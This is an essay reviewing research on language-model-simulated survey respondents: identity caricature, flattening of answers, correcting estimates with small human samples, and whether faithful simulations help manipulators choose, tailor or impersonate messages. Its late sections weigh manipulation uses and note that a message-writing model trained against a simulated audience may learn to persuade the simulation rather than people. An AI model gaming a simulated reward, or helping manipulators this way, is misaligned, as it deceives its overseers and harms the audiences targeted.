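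One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Each identity also had two political questions, which gave 48 comparisons. The models' answers were closer to the outsiders' in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but in only 15 for White people. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The pattern disappeared on tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic, because the persona barely affected the answers.

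White people head the list, which may seem surprising. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race because they see it as the norm, so other people write much of the text that calls someone White. If that is right, a group's exposure to the problem depends on how often outsiders label it, and even a group that isn't marginalised can be affected. The evidence is also uneven. A result of 26 out of 48 is barely more than half, and a statistically significant difference may be small.

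The finding on flattening was much more consistent. Across all four models and all the questions, nearly every measure showed less variety in the simulated answers than in the human ones. The 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five points on the rating scale. When simulating non-binary people, the models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, whereas one real participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated. The ratings were not entirely comparable, since participants rated their own answers and GPT-3.5 rated the models', but measures based on the text gave the same result.

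Wang and colleagues blame flattening on the pre-training penalty, which they think favours likely answers. The formula shows that this penalty is lowest for a model that keeps the unlikely answers too. Their experiment cannot settle whether pre-training causes flattening, because all four models had received further training on conversations. Developers had removed moralising replies from the training data for one of them, but it was still not a purely pre-trained model.

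They also tried three remedies. One was to replace a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, since people's names often appear next to text they wrote. This usually brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those of insiders, though not all the way, and it helped White personas less. Using names cannot help with traits that a name does not reveal, such as impaired vision.

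Another remedy was to raise the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 1.4, up from the default of 1.0, GPT-4 produced gibberish. Its words were then as varied as people's, but its meanings still were not.

The last remedy was to drop demographic labels when a researcher only wants a wide range of reactions, for instance to a new app. Short invented biographies, with details such as a cat named George, generally produced the most variety, and every model could reach its maximum variety without demographic labels. Dropping the labels also avoids some crude stereotypes, such as one open model starting most of its answers with "Oh, girl" when given the role of a Black woman.

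Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed a measure of caricature that requires no human answers. They had GPT-4 write online forum comments and interview answers as 15 kinds of people. They define a caricature as both recognisable and exaggerated. A persona is recognisable if a classifier can tell its text from that of an unspecified "person", and almost all the personas passed that test easily.

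To measure exaggeration, they placed each text on a line that runs from language typical of the topic to language typical of the persona. If $s$ is a text's position on that line, then

$$\text{exaggeration}=\frac{s(\text{persona on topic})-s(\text{anyone on topic})}{s(\text{persona, no topic})-s(\text{anyone on topic})}$$

A score of 0 means the text reads like anybody's comment on the topic. A score of 1 means it reads like the persona talking without any topic, which tends to mean talking about being that kind of person. For example, when GPT-4 commented on computers and electronics as a non-binary person, it wrote mostly about identity.

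Scores on the forum were highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and broadly lowest for men and women. They were also higher for general topics such as health than for specific ones, so a researcher can reduce caricature by asking narrower questions, as most surveys already do. The measure involves no real people, so it cannot show that they would have mentioned their identity less. It can also miss stereotypes. Simulated women scored low even though one of them wrote enthusiastically about her new vacuum cleaner.

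### Whether a simulated answer can speak for anyone

Even if all these faults disappeared and every percentage matched, an objection of principle would remain, because a survey answer is a form of testimony. When a woman tells an interviewer that a clinic turned her away, she vouches for what she says. The interviewer can ask what happened, and she can refuse to answer, correct a misunderstanding or say that the question misses the point. A model can produce the same sentence, but it is at best a good prediction of what someone would say. Nobody vouches for it, and it is not evidence that a clinic turned anyone away.

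Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with AI, including three commercial products. Fourteen cited greater speed and scale, and these arguments often depended on the simulations being accurate enough. Agnew and colleagues argue that accuracy alone would not justify replacing participants. Taking part in research also lets people have their interests represented and influence what others build, and researchers learn things from contact with participants that they would otherwise miss.

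Wang and colleagues connect the objection to a long history of outsiders speaking for marginalised groups. Relatives and carers of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. Researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, who do not get around as blind people do. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues use the term "epistemic injustice" for systematically misrepresenting certain groups as sources of knowledge. They found that five open models rated historically marginalised groups more negatively than 193 human raters did, though the models were rating the groups, not answering as their members.

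These examples all involve getting people wrong, so they do not show that replacing a group's voice is harmful when the numbers are right. A city could consult simulated disabled residents about its bus routes and happen to get exactly the right percentages. The real residents would still lose the chance to raise a problem that the questionnaire left out and to hold the city to what they told it. Bisbee and colleagues have a related worry about polls, which often serve as a check on political power. Simulated opinions come from existing text, so relying on them "risks hard-wiring the past into the present".

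The strength of the objection depends on how the simulation is used. Wang and colleagues consider replacing people with simulations most serious when only a member of the group could answer the question, such as what it is like to be blind. They worry less about simulating political opinions, and even less about simulations that only widen the range of reactions. They accept that simulation may be justified in pilot studies or when the questions would distress participants.

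That ranking seems right, partly because ordinary polls also give people little voice. Respondents choose among options written by somebody else, and a national poll may question 1,500 of more than 250 million American adults. A researcher who uses a simulation to choose between two wordings before asking real people silences nobody. The objection is much stronger when a simulation replaces a public consultation, an in-depth interview or a poll that will influence a decision about the group.

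### The reply that surveys also use models

Defenders of simulation can reply that simulated respondents are an extreme version of a routine practice, since pollsters already adjust the answers they collect. Pollsters give more weight to the kinds of people who rarely respond. They may also fill in missing answers from those of similar respondents, and estimate opinion in small groups with statistical models. Recht, though skeptical of silicon samples, points out that even the most committed pollsters adjust their results with predictive models, and could probably forecast an election from those models alone.

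The reply works for forecasts. Recht distinguishes forecasting an outcome, such as a vote count, from measuring what people think now. A forecaster does not have to talk to anyone, and the result will show whether the forecast was good.

The comparison between silicon samples and survey weighting or imputation is weaker when the goal is measurement. Weighting changes how much each real person's answer counts, and imputation fills in missing answers using other people's answers to the same survey. If the public changes its mind after a scandal, a weighted and imputed survey will pick up at least some of the change, but a silicon sample will miss it unless news of the scandal is in the model's training text or prompt.

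The amount of modelling matters too. If a pollster imputes 10% of the answers and that portion is off by 20 points, the total is off by 2. In a silicon sample the model supplies all the answers, so the same error puts the total off by 20. The reply does show that using a model is not a fault in itself, but a method that is safe for imputing a tenth of the answers may not be safe when it supplies them all.

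Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, contrasts two views on when to trust a simulation whose inner workings nobody understands. Reliabilists will accept one that has a good record of matching human data. Others also want to know how it produces its results, since a flawed process can give the right answer by luck. Survey weights can satisfy both groups because a pollster can publish the formula for anyone to check.

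Researchers currently have to judge a language model by how accurate its past simulations were, and that accuracy may not carry over to the next study. Bisbee and colleagues' method was often less accurate on other questions and in other countries, and a June 2023 update to the model changed the results even for the same prompt. To find out whether a simulation is accurate on a new question, a researcher has to ask at least some real people that question.

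## The case for using simulations only together with human answers

A researcher who has asked some real people a question can use their answers to correct the simulated ones. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) use this idea to develop a middle position in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, where human answers remain the gold standard and simulated answers are "potentially informative observations". In a Harvard talk, *Using LLMs as a Source of Behavioral Data* (2026), van Loon argued that simulations alone offer little evidence for or against a theory, but that it would be irresponsible to ignore their predictions, which are often surprisingly accurate.

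*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on a model's past accuracy alone. A model can have a small average error and still be wrong about the quantity a researcher wants to know. Suppose a model overstates what Democrats donate to charity by $5 and understates what Republicans donate by $5. If the parties are equally large, the average donation is right, but the difference between the parties is wrong by $10. The paper cites a test in which a model predicted 90% of human labels correctly, but 95% confidence intervals based on those predictions contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

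### Correcting a simulation with a small survey

Rectification, or prediction-powered inference, uses human answers to correct an estimate made from simulated ones. Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of adults support a new tax. She simulates answers from the demographic profiles of 10,000 adults, and 62% are in favour. She also asks 500 real people from the same population and simulates their answers from their profiles. Of the real people, 51% support the tax, compared with 60% of their simulated counterparts. The simulation overstated support by 9 points among these 500, so she subtracts 9 points from 62% and gets 53%.

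In symbols, with $y$ for a human answer (1 for support, 0 otherwise) and $\hat y$ for a simulated one, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-\hat y_j\right)$$

where $N$ is 10,000 and $n$ is 500. The first term is the average prediction over the large sample. The second is the average gap between human and simulated answers in the small one.

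If the true level of support is $\theta$ and the model would give $m$ for the whole population, then over many random samples the first term averages $m$ and the second averages $\theta-m$. These add up to $\theta$, so the model's error cancels and the estimate is unbiased, however large that error is. Even if the model answered "yes" for everyone, the estimate would be 100 − 49 = 51%, the same as the human result.

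The same sum can be written as 51 + (62 − 60). The simulated share is 2 points higher among the 10,000 than among the 500, which suggests that the 500 happened to include slightly too few of the kinds of people who support the tax. Rectification uses the simulations only to correct for that chance imbalance.

### What the correction assumes

The two samples must come from the same population, or the researcher must weight them to match it. Suppose the model overstates support by 15 points among people under 50 and by 3 points among older people, and each group makes up half the population. The right correction is 9 points, but if the 500 were all under 50, the pollster would subtract 15 and report 47%.

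She must also use the same model, prompt and settings for both samples, and the model must not have learned from the 500 human answers. If it had, its errors on those people would be unusually small and the correction would be too weak.

Rectification also relies on the human answers being accurate. If supporters of the tax are less willing to answer surveys, or people lie about their views, the resulting errors remain. "Unbiased" means right on average over many samples, so any single estimate can still be wrong, which Hullman and colleagues think researchers often overlook.

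### How many human answers the simulations are worth

Human answers alone are also unbiased if the sample is random, so the reason to add simulations is precision. Simulated answers that are mostly noise make the estimate less precise. The solution is to multiply their contribution by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar y_n+\lambda\left(\bar{\hat y}_N-\bar{\hat y}_n\right)$$

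The bars stand for averages over the large sample ($N$) or the small one ($n$). If the large sample is big enough for its average to be practically exact, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2-2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_{\hat y}+\lambda^2\sigma_{\hat y}^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_{\hat y}$ are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated answers of the same people. The variance is smallest when $\lambda=\rho\sigma_y/\sigma_{\hat y}$, and it then equals $\sigma_y^2(1-\rho^2)/n$. Human answers alone give $\sigma_y^2/n$, so the best weight reduces the variance by a share of $\rho^2$, and $n$ people become worth $n/(1-\rho^2)$.

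The table shows what 500 human answers are worth with the best weight and with a weight of 1, assuming simulated answers vary as much as real ones.

| Correlation | Best weight | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 505 | 278 |
| 0.2 | 521 | 313 |
| 0.3 | 549 | 357 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 980 | 833 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 | 2,500 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the poll's margin of error falls from 4.4 points to 3.8. At 0.2, which is about what researchers have found for digital twins (simulated respondents built from detailed data about real individuals), it falls only to 4.3. The pollster's estimate also moves closer to the human figure of 51%, to about 52% at a correlation of 0.5 and 51.4% at 0.2. With a weight of 1, a correlation below 0.5 makes the estimate worse than using no simulations. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction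 in Randomized Experiments* and say that real predictions commonly fall below it.

Simulated answers help here only if the people whom the model simulates as supporters tend to be the real supporters. Getting the overall percentage of supporters right does not help.

The gains so far are modest. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which gave at most as much information as 11,275 human decisions would have. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) found a maximum gain of 14%. By the formula above, both gains correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.35.

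Krsteski and colleagues simulated people's answers to three questions: how many calories they had eaten in a day, whether they live better than their parents did, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They used two prompting methods and two fine-tuning methods. Without correction, the estimated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. A crude baseline, which used random answers for the two opinion questions and people's answers from the previous day for the diet question, was off by only 24%.

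Rectification with 100 human answers and a tuned weight reduced the errors to between 2.8% and 5.4%. But 100 randomly chosen people would have given an unbiased estimate without any simulations, so the gain in precision is a better test of what the simulations added. That gain averaged between 1% and 7%. With a weight of 1, the simulations reduced the effective size of the human sample by about a third.

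Such gains may not be worth the effort. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) uses illustrative prices of $5 for a human answer and one cent for a prediction. At those prices, the pollster's 10,500 predictions cost $105. If the correlation is 0.2, they are worth about 20 extra people, who would cost $100. If it is 0.5, they are worth about 156 people, who would cost $780. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to estimate the model's bias reliably would be just as happy using that data alone. For many surveys they probably would, unless human answers are very expensive or the correlation is unusually high.

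### Whether to train the model or correct it

Researchers could also use some of their human answers to fine-tune the model, but they cannot use the same answers for correction. Krsteski and colleagues tried different ways of dividing 1,000 answers to the diet question between the two. The error was lowest when 200 went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction. When at most 200 went to fine-tuning, the average error was about 1.2% and the gain in precision was 0.3%. When 600 or more went to fine-tuning, the average error rose to 3.0% and the gain to 1.2%.

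They recommend reserving most human answers for correction, though they describe the exact split as specific to their data. A simple calculation supports this. After 200 of 1,000 answers are used for fine-tuning, the other 800 are worth as much as the original 1,000 only if the correlation reaches about 0.45. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the training data come from old surveys that are already paid for, or when the researcher wants a model that can answer follow-up questions. Rectification corrects the final estimate but leaves each simulated answer as biased as before.

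### Rectification in experiments

An experiment to test a message compares people who saw it with people who did not, so a researcher can correct the simulated average in each condition. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, develop a family of methods for this and show that they give unbiased estimates of the average treatment effect, the average change that the message causes. One of them relies on something that people cannot do. Someone who has seen a message cannot also answer as if they had not, but a model can simulate both answers for the same profile. With 1 for people who saw the message and 0 for people who did not, the estimate is

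$$\hat\tau=\overline{(\hat y^{1}-\hat y^{0})}_N+(\bar y_1-\bar{\hat y}_1)-(\bar y_0-\bar{\hat y}_0)$$

Suppose the message raises simulated support by 12 points across the large sample. Among real participants who saw it, support is 58%, compared with 66% in their simulations, a gap of −8 points. Among those who did not see it, support is 53%, compared with 55% in their simulations, a gap of −2. The corrected effect is 12 − 8 + 2 = 6 points, close to the 5 points estimated from the human answers alone. Simulating each profile both with and without the message also removes some noise, since a profile that leans towards support in one condition usually does so in the other.

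The software guide by van Loon and Kanopka shows how a researcher might spend $5,000. The best plan recruits 970 people and simulates 7,500 profiles twice each, so 97% of the money still goes to human participants. This gives about the same precision as recruiting 1,900 people without simulations. But the example uses artificial predictions that correlate with the human answers at roughly 0.65 to 0.75. At a correlation of 0.2, the plan would give the precision of about 1,010 people at best, barely more than the 1,000 the whole budget could have recruited.

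Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, checked whether digital twins could make up for the missing participants in an experiment that had recruited only 90% of its planned sample. This requires a correlation of about 0.32 between the twins' answers and the human answers among people in the same condition. The highest they found in 12 experiments was 0.26. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects decisions, the simulated effect was reasonably close to the real one (0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76), but the correlation was only 0.003, so the twins would not have reduced the amount of human data needed.

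Arbour and colleagues argue that experimenters do not need special methods and can include the simulated answer as one more background variable in an ordinary regression, alongside age or education. If the simulation is uninformative, the regression gives it almost no weight. They cite a review of eight large social experiments in which adjusting for ordinary background data alone reduced variance by a median of about 25%, as much as a simulation with a correlation of 0.5 with the human answers would. Simulated answers help only if they add information that the background data lack, and Arbour and colleagues expect the greatest benefit in studies with a lot of text or other unstructured data.

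### Why small groups gain least

A single correction for the whole population can make some groups' figures worse. In the earlier example, the model overstated support for the tax by 15 points among people under 50 and by 3 points among older people. Subtracting 9 points from both groups' figures leaves the younger group's 6 points too high and the older group's 6 points too low, which doubles the size of the older group's error. Krsteski and colleagues found this problem when they applied one correction to all groups in the diet survey. The error fell for six of the seven groups they examined, with men's falling from 13.9% to 8.7%, but it rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

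To correct a simulated estimate for a group, a researcher needs human answers from that group. A random sample of 500 will include about 20 members of a group that makes up 4% of the population. If simulated and human answers have a correlation of 0.5, adding the simulations makes the estimate from those 20 people as precise as one from 27 people. The margin of error falls from 22 percentage points to 19, which is still too wide for most purposes.

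Even this is optimistic, because the researcher has to estimate the best weight from the same 20 answers. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for the correlation that simulations must exceed to improve the estimate at all:

$$\rho>\frac{1}{\sqrt{n/2-2}}$$

The threshold is about 0.06 with 500 human answers, 0.14 with 100 and 0.35 with 20.

The correlation is also likely to be lower within a group than across the population. Much of the overall correlation may come from differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, which disappear within a single party. Variance collapse makes this worse. If all the simulated members of a group give the same answer, the corrected estimate is just the average of the human answers.

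Rectification therefore helps least with the people surveys miss, whose answers researchers most want to simulate. The obvious remedy is to interview more of them. Gligorić suggests using simulations to concentrate interviews where the model is least confident. The estimate can still be unbiased if the researcher knows each person's chance of selection and weights the answers accordingly. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) similarly uses past surveys to predict which new questions will need the most human answers.

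### Choosing the settings after seeing the results

Researchers can be tempted to try several prompt wordings and report only the most welcome result. They can do the same with the model, the temperature and the set of traits, because many combinations are defensible. Social scientists call this freedom analytic flexibility.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much the choice of settings affects a simulation's results. He simulated the same 85 people with 252 combinations of settings, using two questionnaires. One asked whether people get what they deserve in life, and the other asked about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two was 0.26 among the real people, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. For the combination that came closest to the human result, raising the temperature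 from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation from 0.24 to −0.18. With only 85 people, the human correlation is uncertain and could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.45, but the simulated range is much wider.

Cummins also repeated the third study from *Out of One, Many*, which compared the associations between survey answers in human and simulated data. He used 500 of the original respondents and 66 combinations of settings, 53 of which produced usable results. The match between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 in the original study. Depending on the settings, a researcher could have concluded that the method works well or that it hardly works. Researchers also cannot look up the best settings in earlier work, because settings that did well on one task often did badly on another.

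Cummins recommends that researchers register their settings in advance, report results for all reasonable alternatives, and choose settings using one part of the human data and then test them on the rest. This last step needs a large sample. When he tried it on the 85 people, the best settings gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, close to the human figure of 0.165. In the second half, the same settings gave −0.02, compared with a human figure of 0.357. With the 500 respondents, the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

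Rectification limits how much the choice of settings can change a result. In the tax poll, whichever settings the pollster used, simulations with a weight of 0.2 would typically move the estimate less than half a point from the human figure. But the correction is guaranteed to be unbiased only if she chooses the settings without looking at the human answers she uses to make it. If she tries 50 prompts and reports the most convenient estimate, some bias returns.

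## Two views on whether faithful simulation helps manipulators

Several researchers who build simulated respondents warn that more accurate simulations would also help manipulators. There are good reasons to doubt this, mainly that a manipulator's biggest problems may have little to do with knowing the audience.

### What counts as manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what people believe or do. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about their goals and offers facts and reasons that people can weigh for themselves. Manipulation bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

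Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes accounts based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, and finds problems with all of them. A definition that includes every appeal to emotion would count graphic warnings about smoking. Requiring manipulation to be hidden would exclude open pressure such as nagging, and so would defining it as influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. This last definition still leaves hard cases. A surgeon, for instance, can say that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and the first wording seems to persuade more patients to have it. Both statements are true, and philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who picks the more effective one is manipulating the patient.

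A simulated audience cannot settle such cases, because it shows only which wording gets more people to agree. A vaccination campaign and a fraudster could both use one to search for the most effective message, and the result may be a sound argument or a lie.

How manipulative a message is and how well it works are also separate questions. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Evidence that simulation makes messages more effective would therefore not show that it makes them more manipulative, though such evidence would still matter to anyone worried about manipulators.

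### The case that faithful simulation is dangerous

A tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, give two examples of dual-use simulations. A simulation of the crowd at a large event could help planners find flaws in an evacuation procedure, or help an attacker cause as much harm as possible. A simulation of a country's immigrants could help a government design better housing and health services. It could also help nativist leaders predict how immigrants would respond to different enforcement operations, and use those predictions to deport as many of them as possible.

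Both examples use the same technology, but they differ in who uses it and what power those users have over the people simulated. Luo and colleagues conclude that simulations could "optimize mechanisms for manipulation and social control", and they want conditions on their use in policy. However, their examples mostly involve force rather than manipulation. One harm they list is that politicians could use a simulation's forecasts to justify harsher border controls. This could happen even if the simulation were inaccurate, as long as the public believed the forecasts.

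The argument that faithful simulation helps manipulators is that someone who can predict a group's reactions can cheaply search for whatever sways it. Suppose a campaign has 100 candidate messages and wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in support between any two of them. If support is near 50%, it needs about 1,570 people per message, or 157,000 in all. At the earlier prices of $5 per human answer and one cent per simulated one, the test would cost $785,000 with people and $1,570 with a simulation. The saving is useful only if the simulation predicts reactions to the messages accurately. Adding simulated respondents reduces random error, but if the model's predictions about a message are wrong, all 1,570 simulated answers will tend to be wrong in the same way.

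Simulation is also harder to detect than a test on real people. Participants in a real test see the messages and can report them, and a survey company or advertising platform will have records. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about cyberattackers, who can escape oversight by running capable models offline. Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt simulations slowly, partly because voters distrust AI and elected officials have to answer for their decisions. Covert manipulators do not face these constraints, so they might start using simulations sooner than public agencies do.

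Many of the warnings come from people who build or test simulations. Argyle and colleagues warned about faithful models "coupled with other computational and methodological advances", so they did not claim that fidelity alone would be enough. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) draw on more than 11,000 studies of human subjects to decide which traits simulated people should have. Building a population this way costs less than $0.50 per task, not counting the simulation itself. They warn that "realistic synthetic audiences could be used to optimize persuasive messaging", but they also list the same use, testing marketing messages on synthetic audiences, among the benefits.

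Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, found that more detailed and realistic descriptions brought simulated personality scores closer to those of real people at different ages. They warn that predicting a population's personalities could aid surveillance, manipulation or political influence. But their closest match came from descriptions of fictional characters. A simulation can therefore resemble a population without containing information about any of its members, and a manipulator would still need data about particular people to target them.

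In *HumanLLM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to act out 244 psychological patterns, such as conformity and obedience to authority. The patterns are not tied to demographic groups, so the models do not simulate subgroups, but the project raises the same worry about manipulation. They warn of a "heightened capacity for social engineering", which usually means tricking people into handing over money or information. They advise against using the models for political messaging, yet have released both the models and the training data publicly.

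HumanLLM also describes a conflict between fidelity and safety, since a model that plays antisocial people convincingly may produce harmful or manipulative text. That is plausible, because Lyman and colleagues found instruction-trained models reluctant to express dislike of other groups. Removing that reluctance would make a simulation of prejudice more accurate and the model less safe. The claim about social engineering is more speculative, because the HumanLLM tests measured how well the models played characters, and playing someone who obeys authority is a different skill from exploiting their obedience.

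None of these warnings is based on an experiment in which a simulation made a message more effective with real people. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) examines how simulated Reddit users change their stance when the surrounding discussion changes, and warns that the same techniques could help someone craft persuasive messages or fabricate public opinion. But it explicitly treats these changes as facts about the model, not as evidence that real people would change their minds.

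### The case that it makes little difference

Manipulators may have more trouble reaching people than working out what to say. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distributing a message often costs more than producing it. People also have more to lose by changing their beliefs in real life than in an experiment, and they may hear competing views. If one message persuades 10 of every 1,000 people who see it and another persuades 12, choosing the better one has the same effect as showing the weaker one to 20% more people. That is useful to a manipulator who already has an audience, but not to one who has none.

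The evidence so far gives this view some support. The *International AI Safety Report* says that when AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little evidence that people had shared the content widely. Only about 1% of the social media content that fact-checkers and others flagged as misleading was classed as AI-generated. These findings are weak evidence about simulation, because a message that a human wrote and then tested on a simulated audience would not count as AI-generated. The investigations also cover only the operations that were detected.

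Campaigns with money can already test messages on real people, though few would test 100 messages. Testing five would cost about $39,000 at the same prices, which a national campaign or a government could easily afford, and the results would be more trustworthy than simulated ones. Simulation would therefore be most useful to people who cannot pay for a test or cannot risk being seen running one. It could also help a rich campaign narrow 100 messages to five, just as a researcher might use it before a study.

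A manipulator may not need a faithful simulation. Someone who poses as an immigrant to anger people who dislike immigrants wants to match those readers' expectations, and a caricature may do this better than an accurate portrayal. If so, more faithful simulations would not help this person, and the flaws that critics complain about would not hinder them.

An inaccurate simulation misleads anyone who relies on it, including manipulators. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports that simulating each person in a population independently does not produce a realistic distribution of answers, and it calls its negative results "a safety property". Its licence still forbids using the released materials to target individuals or profile voters.

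Inaccuracy offers limited protection, because manipulators may tolerate errors that researchers cannot. If two messages would raise support by 2 and 4 points, choosing by coin toss gives an average gain of 3 points. A simulation that picks the better message 60% of the time gives 3.2, a fifth of the improvement that perfect knowledge would bring. Such a simulation is a poor basis for a scientific paper, but it may be worth a few dollars to a propagandist. Inaccurate simulations can also harm people when no manipulator is involved. Luo and colleagues warn that an untested simulation could mislead a well-meaning official into designing the wrong services for immigrants.

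### Choosing messages with a simulated audience

The two views are hard to compare because "fidelity" and "manipulation" can each mean several things. A simulation could help a manipulator choose messages, tailor them to different groups, or pose as a member of a group, and each use requires a different kind of accuracy.

To choose a message, the manipulator needs a simulation that ranks messages in the right order. The percentages themselves can be badly wrong, as in this invented example:

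| Share supporting a policy | No message | After message A | After message B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50% | 56% | 52% |
| Simulation X | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| Simulation Y | 50% | 52% | 55% |

Simulation X is off by 8 to 20 points but correctly ranks message A first. Simulation Y is never off by more than 4 points, which would be respectable for a silicon sample, but it ranks the wrong message first. X is therefore more useful to a propagandist choosing a message, even though Y would serve a pollster better. Evidence that simulations make poor polls does not show that they are useless for choosing messages.

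Some research needs the same accuracy that a propagandist needs. A health agency that uses simulated respondents to choose between two vaccination leaflets also needs the simulation to rank the messages correctly. Researchers need this accuracy too if they want to measure how manipulative an AI model is without exposing real people to it. Akbulut and colleagues note that tests on simulated users are only as good as the simulation, and they recruited human participants instead. For this kind of research, it seems impossible to make simulations better for researchers without also making them better for manipulators.

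Someone could go further and train a language model to write messages, rewarding it whenever a simulated audience changes its mind. This requires a more accurate simulation, because a model that tries thousands of messages will tend to find those whose effect the simulation overestimates. It may therefore learn to persuade the simulation rather than people. Researchers could test this by showing real people messages selected using a simulated audience, alongside messages by the same writer that were not selected this way, and measuring which change more minds.

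### Tailoring messages to groups

Tailoring, or microtargeting, means adapting a message to the traits of the person or group that receives it. It requires accurate predictions of how groups differ in their reactions to a message, which researchers call effect heterogeneity. Knowing how their opinions differ is not enough, because two parties may be 50 points apart in their support for a tax and the same argument can still shift both by the same amount.

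Even real differences in how groups react to messages may be of no use to a campaign. Suppose message A raises support by 5 points among younger people and 3 among older people, while message B raises it by 3 and 2. The campaign would then do best to send everyone message A, however much it knows about the two groups. Tailoring helps only if the most effective message differs between groups. If message B instead raised support by 1 point among younger people and 5 among older people, and the groups were equally large, sending each group its better message would raise support by 5 points on average, compared with 4 if everyone got message A.

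A study of why a message works for some groups and not for others needs this same accuracy, but a poll of each group's current opinion does not. If simulations that exaggerate differences in opinion between groups also exaggerate differences in how those groups react to messages, they could lead a manipulator to write separate messages where one would work.

A fair test has to compare tailored messages with the best single message, because almost any message will beat a bad one. It should also compare messages that a simulation matched to each group with messages that a person matched using ordinary knowledge of the group. Otherwise a benefit of tailoring could be mistaken for a benefit of simulation.

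### Posing as a member of a group

An impostor needs to sound plausible, which a model can do without reproducing people's opinions faithfully. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) had three small open models predict how particular people would reply to a post or news article, based on their earlier replies. They fine-tuned the models on 3,800 users in each of three languages and tested them on another 650. In Luxembourgish, which is rare in training data, fine-tuning shortened one model's replies from about three times the length of the real ones to close to the right length. But for all three models, the meaning of the replies moved slightly further from what people had written.

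In one English example, the fine-tuned model's reply sounded like something a person would post but expressed nearly the opposite attitude to the real reply. A user had complained about a meeting that could have been an email. The real reply was a laughing "Story of my life," while the model wrote that the user should be grateful to have a job. This error might not matter to an impostor, but it would give a researcher the wrong answer about what the person replying thinks.

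Most survey research does not need plausible speech, because respondents only choose from a list of options. Simulated interviews and open-ended questions need both plausible speech and accurate content. More accurate survey percentages for Black Republicans or women over 65 would therefore do little to help an impostor. If a model only learned to sound more like members of these groups, it could help an impostor without producing better research data.

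How much accuracy an impostor needs also depends on the readers. Outsiders may accept a stereotype that members of the group would recognize as false. A test could show outsiders and members posts by real members of the group, posts from a detailed simulation of a member, and posts from a model that knows only the group's name. It would have to measure separately whether readers can spot the impostors and whether the posts change their minds. An undetected impostor is no use to a manipulator if readers ignore its posts.

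## How closely simulated subgroups match real ones today

Suppose a country consists of two equally large groups, and 60% of one and 40% of the other support a policy. A simulation that puts support at 80% and 20% is off by 20 points for each group and triples the gap between them. Its estimate of overall support is still right, because both pairs of figures average 50%, so a pollster who checked only the total would miss the errors.

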